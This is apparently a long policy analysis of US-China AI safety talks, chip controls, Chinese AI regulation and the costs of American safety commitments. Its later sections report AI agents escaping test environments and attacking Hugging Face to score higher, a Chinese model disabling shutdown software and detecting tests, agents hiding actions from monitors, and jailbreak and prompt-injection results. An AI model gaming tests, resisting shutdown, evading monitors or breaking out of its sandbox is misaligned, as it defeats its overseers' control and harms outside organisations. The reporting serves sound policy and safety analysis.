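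The first notice could be short. It would have to include the hospital's name, the time of entry, the internet addresses the agent used, whether the developer had shut the agent down, and the name of an engineer to call. It could leave out the model's name, its weights and how it escaped from the test.

The security flaw the agent used to get in is harder to handle. The hospital needs to know about it to keep other intruders out. But other hospitals may run the same software, and anyone who learns of the flaw could attack them before they fix it. The American staff might first tell the hospital which service to disconnect and tell the software's maker about the flaw, then send Beijing the technical details once a fix is available.

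Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also claim that a private company had lost control of an agent. The notice would be more credible if it arrived before the hospital had complained, if the addresses matched those in the hospital's records, and if the intrusion stopped when the Americans said it would. These signs would not prove the claim. The developer's records would be better evidence, but sharing them would reveal more about the model, and they would be less useful if the agent had been able to falsify them.

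The channel also has to work when the affected country notices the problem first. If that country were China, Beijing would call to ask whether an American AI system was responsible, and Washington would have to ask its companies. If Washington had no power to require an answer, it might truthfully say that it did not know, which would not reassure Beijing. The same steps would apply, with the roles reversed, to a Chinese AI agent in an Ohio hospital.

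If the agent had entered a nuclear command system instead of a hospital, Sisson would advise skipping most of this and informing both leaders quickly. When the two governments set a threshold, they therefore need to decide who receives a notice as well as when to send it.

### What each kind of exchange gives away

The two governments might exchange more than incident notices. The 2025 study *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall and co-authors, notes that "cooperation on AI safety" covers activities with very different risks. It assesses whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It identifies verification research and writing shared protocols as the most promising areas.

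Applying those concerns to the exchanges that officials have discussed or might propose gives roughly the following order, from least to most revealing.

| Exchange | What a rival could gain | A version that gives away less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident notices | Knowledge of a security flaw or of a company's weak controls | Target, time and remedy, without the method |
| Testing methods | Knowledge about weapons risks; a guide to passing the tests | Rules for running and scoring tests, tried on open models |
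| Safeguards | Ways round the other side's protections; a more reliable product | Principles and measured results, without working code |
| Model details | A more capable model | None needed for safety talks |

Testing methods vary the most in how risky they are to share. Some involve ordinary scientific questions, such as how many times to run a test, how to record an agent's actions and how to compare results across languages. The institutes' joint exercises dealt with questions of this kind. Sharing a set of questions that test whether a model can help design a pathogen is riskier, because the questions themselves may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who has them can train a model to score well without making it safer. Bessent's phrase "best practices" could refer to either kind of testing method.

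Safeguards are different because each country benefits when the other's are good. An American hospital is safer if Chinese models refuse to help attack it, so there is a reason to share some safety techniques even with a rival. But an attacker who knows the exact design of a filter can work out what it misses, and a method that makes a model follow safety instructions more reliably may also make it follow customers' instructions more reliably. That second effect would benefit the rival commercially, though probably only a little compared with getting the weights or training methods.

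These talks should not cover model details. The two governments can warn each other, compare tests and agree on when a human must be in charge without learning how each other's companies train their models. The fear that consultation means handing over technology is a reason to write the agenda carefully, but it applies to very little of what Washington and Beijing have put on theirs.

Joint work on verification can deepen cooperation without revealing more. Each side would be reluctant to trust a checking device that the other had designed alone, because it might contain a back door, so they have a practical reason to develop one together. They could also do this research before deciding whether to let inspectors in.

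The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should China and the US discuss next in their AI dialogue?"), suggests another subject: what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could compare these duties, and even align them, by exchanging legal texts, which would reveal almost nothing technical. The politics would be harder, at least in Washington, where Trump has said he is reluctant to add new guardrails in case they make the country lose its lead.

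### Chip restrictions during the talks

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips they do not own. These companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and earlier rules were less clear about the legality of renting than of buying the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the new rule would stop companies from using such arrangements to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

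According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of a chip's power used in American export rules. The technology site TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between buildings.

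The rule also covers chips already installed. If a foreign data centre starts using them to serve a Chinese customer above the limit, it needs American permission. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, except when the buyer is American-owned. The White House had consulted Singapore and Brazil in July 2023, and Singapore belongs to the institute network. Taking part in safety consultations evidently does not exempt a country from chip controls.

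The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the AI dialogue with China, so he evidently saw no contradiction between the talks and the new restriction.

A US rule targeting remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi received Trump warmly. The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, amid allegations about his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, did not derail the summit either. China called the spying accusations groundless, and Bessent said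 the matter did not come up.

Similarly, Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and China still attended. Talks and restrictions can therefore run side by side, which is evidence against the view that the United States must relax its controls before China will discuss safety. It does not show that the restrictions are harmless to the talks. China had other reasons to stay on good terms with Trump in November, including the trade truce, and Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". If China no longer needed the truce, it might respond to new restrictions by cancelling an AI meeting, especially as the same officials run both sets of negotiations.

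### Whether more is attainable

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In remarks reported by VOA, he argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so the United States does not want to slow down, and China does not want to lock in its disadvantage. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

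Chan agrees that there is a limit to what the talks can achieve, and said that an arms control treaty for AI, or any other grand bargain, was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But he thinks the American lead helps the two sides achieve what is possible. He told AFP, in a report in The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in being ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough could make Washington less willing to talk just when it had the most reason to.

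American policy gives the sceptics plenty of support. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Bessent calls the American laboratories "our shield" against foreign AI and says the best protection is for them to keep their substantial lead. On that view, safety comes chiefly from being ahead, and an agreement that slowed the laboratories would make the country less safe even if China kept to it. But while a lead may help American companies defend against Chinese models, it does not stop their own AI agents from breaking into a foreign network.

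Bessent also said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". This is hard to accept, because Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than an opponent. A rule that keeps a person in every decision slows those decisions, and a commander who suspects the other side of cheating will be tempted to break it. The understanding was never written down, and of everything the two leaders have discussed, it is the promise most exposed to the rivalry.

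Other specialists had low expectations that the talks could meet. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about how each side sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson expected no breakthrough in November, but thought that even a modest agreement could be built on later.

McGuire's reasoning is persuasive about limits on development, where one country can get ahead if the other holds back. It is less persuasive about incident notices, because neither country gains on the other if a hospital in Chengdu or Ohio mistakes a laboratory accident for an attack. Most of what a notice system still needs is domestic: a duty on companies to report, an agreed threshold for reporting, and a few engineers with the authority to call the other side.

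## What Chinese AI developers have promised and what binds them

A Chinese company has to file its chatbot with the government before offering it to the public, which no federal law requires of OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese developers are therefore regulated, contrary to the common complaint that only American ones are, but most of China's binding rules concern what a model tells Chinese users. Very few would stop it from helping someone break into a foreign hospital's network. Chinese developers have so far mostly made promises about dangers of that sort, so the complaint is closer to the truth there.

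### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

China has no single AI law. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes a collection of regulations and mandatory national standards, in which the interim measures of July 2023 cover generative AI. Another law firm's review, MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, finds the rules increasingly prescriptive, with detailed duties to keep a product open to audit. For an ordinary chatbot, the work goes roughly in this order:

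1. The company puts its training data in order and builds a system for managing content. According to *China's AI Governance*, an online guide, the answers must fit "socialist core values".
2. It carries out a security assessment.
3. It files the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.
4. It sets up real-name checks on users and labels for synthetic content. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists both among the duties in China's rules on AI-generated media.
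5. It offers the product to app stores, which have to check that it complies before they list it.

The interim measures exempt research that has not reached the public, so a company could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything.

The newsletter *AI Safety in China* compares the filing process to a licensing regime. It counts 238 AI systems registered in 2024 and 302 since the measures began. By May 2026 the total was 796, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China AI Regulation Quick Reference Card* (2026), which is a vendor's summary and not a strong source. If that number is even roughly right, filing is tedious, but developers have completed it for hundreds of products.

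Chinese companies do face penalties, though, and they also lose products and time to regulation. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the regulator may take down services that have not filed, especially popular ones, and notes that the founder of a service called Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI generated. Companion chatbots that imitate people need a further security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users. The privacy association IAPP reported that some major platforms suspended their role-play agents while they reviewed the new requirements.

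### Political control and public danger

According to *AI Safety in China*, the filing process tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. The table sorts the main duties by their apparent purpose and by whether they would reduce the dangers that governments discussed at Bletchley: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

| Duty | Main purpose | Effect on the Bletchley dangers |
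| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that fit "socialist core values" | Political control | None |
| Real-name checks | Political control, tracing offenders | Small; they may help police find someone who misuses a hosted model |
| Security assessment and filing | Control of content, some protection against bias | Small |
| Labels on synthetic content | Preventing deception | Indirect |
| Extra assessment of companion chatbots | Protecting users | None |

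Some of these duties do more than serve the Communist Party. The White House commitments of July 2023 included researching bias and marking AI-generated images, so Chinese law requires some things that American companies only volunteered to do. But the Chinese filing rules have no clear equivalent of the American companies' promise to test models for dangerous abilities.

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed Chinese developers and found that Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, according to the Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The rules do not require frontier developers to assess risks based on what their models can do, or to publish such assessments.

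Chinese officials are aware of the dangers. On 14 September 2026 a national standards committee, supervised by the Cyberspace Administration, issued a new version of its AI safety governance framework. The news site Arab 48 reports that it warns of models that take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and hide their abilities. These risks are all familiar to American safety researchers. According to SemiAnalysis, however, the framework imposes no mandatory duties at any level of capability.

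### The drafts of autumn 2026

That may soon change. In July, Chinese authorities began building a state-led benchmark for testing models, though Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it targets data leaks and hallucinations, which are fairly mild risks. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries made a more serious proposal when they published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI.

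According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, getting round cyber defences, escaping test environments or replicating itself. The White House asked American companies to look for similar capabilities in 2023. The ban would also partly address Huw Roberts's worry, before Bletchley, that an attacker whom Western models refuse could turn to a Chinese one. A commerce ministry spokesperson cited the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure by "non-state actors or malicious entities" as a reason for the controls, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

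Developers could still export frontier models without such abilities, but only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would be subject to the rule if it took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (individual weights), or ranked in the world's top ten on some public measure. No released Chinese model is thought to reach the computing threshold, and the largest used about a fifth of that amount. Four models pass the size threshold, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

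The computing threshold is the same figure that President Biden used in a 2023 order and California later put into law, and the ministry said it had referred to international practice. So an American rule can influence a Chinese one without anyone consulting Beijing. This is slight evidence against the idea that China will adopt only rules it helped to write, since it concerns a single number, and a limit that no Chinese company exceeds is easy to copy.

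The draft covers only exports, which greatly limits it as a safety rule. A company could still offer the same model to customers in China if it met the domestic rules. The controls also serve to keep valuable technology in China, as ChinaTalk's analysis makes clear. Exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies, but the bans and licences had not taken effect when the draft appeared.

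On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it was speeding up legislation on how companies develop and use AI. One of its officials said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS. If this becomes a legal duty, China will have the domestic reporting system that Paul Triolo thinks an incident channel needs.

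### Promises made in Seoul and in China

The best-known voluntary promise by a Chinese developer is the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies agreed to on 21 May 2024. Each company promised to set a threshold at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below that threshold, and not develop or deploy the model if it could not. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The companies would set their own thresholds, so they could choose lenient ones.

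Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that makes the GLM models and now calls itself Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory. South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024) reported its signing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the drafters of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they thought the text would be of limited use without them. Carnegie adds that the poor turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. MLex (2025) reported that a second Chinese developer, 01.ai, had joined the list by February 2025.

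Chinese companies were readier to sign at home. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, accepted a set of safety commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to a state-backed think tank. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the text closely mirrors the one from Seoul. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarises what the companies agreed to:

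- set up teams to manage safety and risk
- test models rigorously
- protect data and secure their infrastructure
- be more open
- support safety research

Its headings resemble those of the Seoul text, but AGORA's summary mentions neither a threshold of intolerable risk nor a promise to stop. Those were the parts of the Seoul text that could have required a company to give something up.

A company that declined the foreign version and signed a similar one seven months later may have preferred the weaker text. It may also have found it awkward to take instructions from a British and South Korean initiative, or hard to turn down an alliance with state backing. If who was asking mattered more than the text, a foreign government that wants a Chinese company to adopt a guideline might do better to let a Chinese body issue it. In January 2025, Carnegie Endowment researchers hoped that the similar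 texts would lead to a common industry standard, with more Chinese signatures in Paris.

Detailed Chinese plans for managing frontier risks have come more from research institutes than from companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published one in July 2025 that sets "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. At least three government-backed institutions had published tests for frontier risks by the end of 2024, according to *AI Safety in China*. DeepSeek says in a public document that it evaluates safety, runs mock attacks on its models and has internal systems for managing risk, Arab 48 reports. The document describes policy and does not show how any particular model performed.

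### What outsiders have been able to check

SemiAnalysis collected 857 models that nine large Chinese developers, including Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and searched the accompanying documents for safety results. It found published results for the specific model in 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent. Nine of those 31 had a result by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

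The headline number makes Chinese developers' record look worse than it is, partly because SemiAnalysis did not credit a main model's result to its smaller versions. A company that releases one model in eight sizes and tests only the largest scores one out of eight. The count also includes 116 research models, and developers may have run tests without publishing the results. SemiAnalysis warned against using the companies' percentages to rank them on safety. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, although the leading ones publish safety reports for some major models. A more damaging finding, which does not depend on how small models are counted, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results on all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

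In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives the results. DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100 per cent of tests that used publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models. The centre also tested whether planted malicious instructions could take over an AI agent. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out users' login codes in 37 per cent of those tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models.

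CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their weights, without any filters the company may have on its own service. This is a fair test of what a hacker can download, but it is less representative of what ordinary DeepSeek customers use. CAISI also works for a government that wants people to buy American products, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, the difference is too large for these reservations to account for all of it.

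The same study also shows what binding rules can do. DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government positions in 12 per cent of its answers in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI was running the weights, so this tendency was in the model itself. DeepSeek had apparently trained the model to follow some of what Chinese law demands, but had given it hardly any of the resistance to harmful requests that the company promised in December 2024 to test for.

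In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model. Its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In one of ten attempts, it completed an entire attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself if someone directed it to and gave it network access. Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment at AISI, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

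Chinese testers have begun to publish too. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026 without funding from the company. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the group found that the model was safer than its predecessors but still sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down. The model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave worse in ordinary use. Reuters said it was unusual for a Chinese group to publish such a report about a domestic model. Its publication suggests that such criticism is at least permitted.

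### How far behind Chinese models are

No measure of the gap between Chinese and American AI is complete. The two most widely quoted ones compare open models with closed models, so they are a rough guide to that gap only because the best open models have lately been Chinese.

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability; open against closed models | Open models 4 months behind |
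| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks; open against closed models | Open models 4 to 7 months behind |
| AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Exploiting known flaws in a browser component; Kimi K3 against leading American models | 32.2 per cent against 76.2 per cent |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index. It found that open models have trailed by an average of eight points since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of the comparison put the lag at three months, so by this measure the open models have fallen slightly further behind.

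Chinese models have been catching up on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. But a lag of a few months can hide a large difference in what models can do on the hardest tasks. In the browser test, which used 41 real flaws, the leading American models took full control in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in none.

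Rankings change faster than either measure suggests. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index when it came out in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). All these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

Any edge that light regulation may have given Chinese developers has not put them in front. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, and argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory is what limits China's computing power. An American safety test does not relieve that shortage. Some Chinese progress may also depend on American releases. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale "distillation", which means training a model on the answers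 of a better one. To the extent the accusation is true, delaying an American model would also delay the Chinese models trained on its answers.

### Whether signing changed Zhipu

Zhipu signed at Seoul and its main Chinese rivals did not, which creates a small natural experiment. If signing mattered, Zhipu should by now behave differently from Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent.

There is little sign that Zhipu acted on its Seoul commitments in the two years after it made them. A SemiAnalysis review that included Zhipu found no major Chinese developer with public test results across the three main dangers. The review covered test results rather than safety frameworks, so it does not settle whether Zhipu published the framework it had promised. But a company that took the commitments seriously would have had good reason to publish such results. In June 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as an open model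 with cyber abilities close to those of the best closed models from a few months earlier.

The evidence in Zhipu's favour is that in August, before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This was two months before the draft export controls, so Zhipu was not reacting to them. It may have been keeping a promise, but it may equally have been reacting to the events of July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3.

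Zhipu's rivals then did as much or more without signing at Seoul. Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept back the weights of its newest flagship model. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the proposed export ban and other signals from Beijing. The signature probably changed Zhipu's conduct very little, since the Seoul commitments carried no penalty, while pressure from the Chinese government appears to have changed the whole industry's conduct within weeks. A government hoping to influence Chinese developers therefore has more to gain from persuading Chinese regulators than from collecting company signatures.

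### What remains after the weights are public

Most safety guidelines are written for models that the developer still controls, where it can watch for misuse, close a customer's account or add a filter when someone finds a new jailbreak. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove the guardrails. China's own controls fail on downloaded copies too, because people can run them without giving their real names, and users in other countries are outside the Chinese filing system.

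Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

Open release also makes it more important that every developer signs. When companies rent out access to their models, good safeguards at nine out of ten of them leave a criminal with fewer places to go and a greater risk of detection. But if nine out of ten companies withhold the weights of a dangerous model and the tenth publishes a model just as capable, the criminal can use that one. This is a strong reason to include Chinese developers in any guideline on open release, and equally a reason to include Meta and Google, which have both published weights.

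For a developer that publishes weights, the useful measures all come before release. It can test the model, leave material on attacks out of the training data, warn the owners of vulnerable systems, or withhold the weights. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, thinks that removing the attack material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no method can completely remove the risk. Someone with enough data and computing power might still teach the model what its developer left out.

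A common rule against releasing model weights openly would mainly affect Chinese companies, since the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed anyway. ChinaTalk's analysis describes openness as China's "secret sauce", which helped companies behind the frontier win users and trust around the world, though they lost revenue by it. Beijing could reasonably suspect that the rule was intended to put Chinese companies at a disadvantage.

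Beijing has not yet decided how much of this openness to give up. Under the October draft, technology that is already public stays exempt, and exports of open-source AI could receive automatic licences. Colville thinks the main question is whether the draft will mean extra paperwork or real control over open models. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies an incentive to rush to release large models before the rule becomes final, which is the opposite of what a safety rule should do. Other governments have not solved the problem either. Zeng and colleagues assessed 24 countries, and fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements on their indicator for data, supply chains and the open-source ecosystem.

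For now, the people who run hospitals and power grids have to prepare in the time between a closed model becoming able to find weaknesses in their systems and an open model catching up. The Decoder reported AISI's warning that this time is getting shorter. AISI's July measurement put it at between four and seven months.

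## What safety commitments have cost American developers

The companies' record is one way to test the claim that safety guidelines make American developers lose their edge over China. Sixteen companies, nearly all American, have signed the White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. If keeping the commitments were a serious handicap, the companies that kept most of them should have fallen behind.

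### How sixteen signatories scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator they found enough evidence it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The team settled the rest by discussion.

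The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the top two also dominate progress at the frontier, so keeping the promises evidently did not stop them from leading. It may not have helped them either, since rich companies can afford both better models and more people to write safety documents. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the way the first group already did business.

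These scores are limited evidence of what companies did. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence, and just one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish what companies had done. A company with excellent security that it never discussed would score zero for it. A point is not proof of effort either. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking, which helped lift the average for that promise to 92 per cent. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

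Every indicator also has the same weight. Companies earned one point for reporting what their models could do, which helps sell the models, and all sixteen did so. Showing that they had tested for every danger on the White House list also earned one point, and only OpenAI and Anthropic did that.

The study is evidence that signing required little. Apple satisfied four of the 30 indicators and suffered no penalty. It had signed only five months before the cut-off, but it is still hard to see how its signature could have helped a Chinese rival. The study does not measure what compliance cost, or what the companies would have done if they had never signed.

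### What each promise takes from a company

The eight promises differ a good deal in what they require a company to give up. The table gives a judgement of how each affects speed, money and secrecy, the parts of a competitive edge that matter here.

| Promise | Main cost | Effect on a company's edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-team models | Speed, money | Can delay a release if testers find something serious |
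| Share information about risks | Secrecy | Small loss, partly repaid by what others share |
| Protect unreleased weights | Money, some speed | Protects the edge |
| Reward outside reports of flaws | Money | Slight gain, since outsiders find flaws cheaply |
| Mark AI-made sound and images | Money | Very little |
| Publish reports on new models | Some secrecy | Informs rivals, but also advertises the model |
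| Research bias, privacy and other risks | Money | Very little |
| Build AI for problems such as cancer | None beyond normal business | May open new markets |

Red-teaming is the only commitment that adds a step between finishing a model and releasing it. Only some of the testing time is due to the commitment, because a company with paying customers would test its product anyway. The extra work is testing for dangers that customers never ask about, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

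Most companies seem to have given up little secrecy. All sixteen belonged to a consortium run by the US AI safety institute, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that they shared non-public information through it. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the government, because both had agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York have since passed laws imposing duties similar to the commitments to publish reports. A developer covered by those laws loses almost nothing more by making the same commitment voluntarily.

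Weight security is the promise that most clearly serves competition with China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal weights or copy research secrets overnight. Yet this promise had the lowest average score, 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper that scored the companies also gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits its company scores.) Some of the companies' silence is sensible, since detailed descriptions of their security would help attackers. But each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so some public disclosure is possible.

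Good security takes time and money. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security on the systems in which it trains and tests models, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks models for signs of unauthorised behaviour as they work, adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. A less careful rival avoids these costs, but OpenAI accepted them because of something its own models had done.

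### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

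OpenAI already had tools that could have detected what the agents intended. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not used them in this test because it underestimated the system, according to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI keeps frontier model training on hold").

Anthropic had trouble of its own. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training. The main interruptions were these:

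| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October |

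OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August measures to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework, its own plan for managing severe risks. At that level the framework requires safeguards during development, before any release. So a voluntary promise delayed OpenAI, though not by much. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* says the large run restarted on 28 August, and AFP reported that the company began releasing Astra on 3 September.

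The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. A company in that position would have had to stop and look for the flaw even if it had never signed a safety commitment. The pause was also useful because OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and they found unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors.

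OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. In internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Shelving a finished model is more expensive than a short pause, because the developer has already paid to train it and earns nothing from it. OpenAI has not said how much it lost.

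The two OpenAI training pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, so the pauses equal roughly an eighth of that gap. The full delay was probably longer, since many of Astra's workloads stayed on hold after the first two weeks, though OpenAI's executives gave no estimate of the total. Parrack thinks that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have together set the company back "weeks to months".

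He also argues that a steadier pace might have been just as fast overall, because it would have avoided some of these setbacks. Pachocki's admission about the unused monitoring supports him, at least for July. Safety commitments don't account for all the lost time, since a good part of it came from having too few safety measures.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition can lead a developer to weaken a safety commitment before keeping it has required any sacrifice. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls the first of its kind, in September 2023. The policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

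OpenAI's framework has included a similar exception since April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly discloses that it is doing so.

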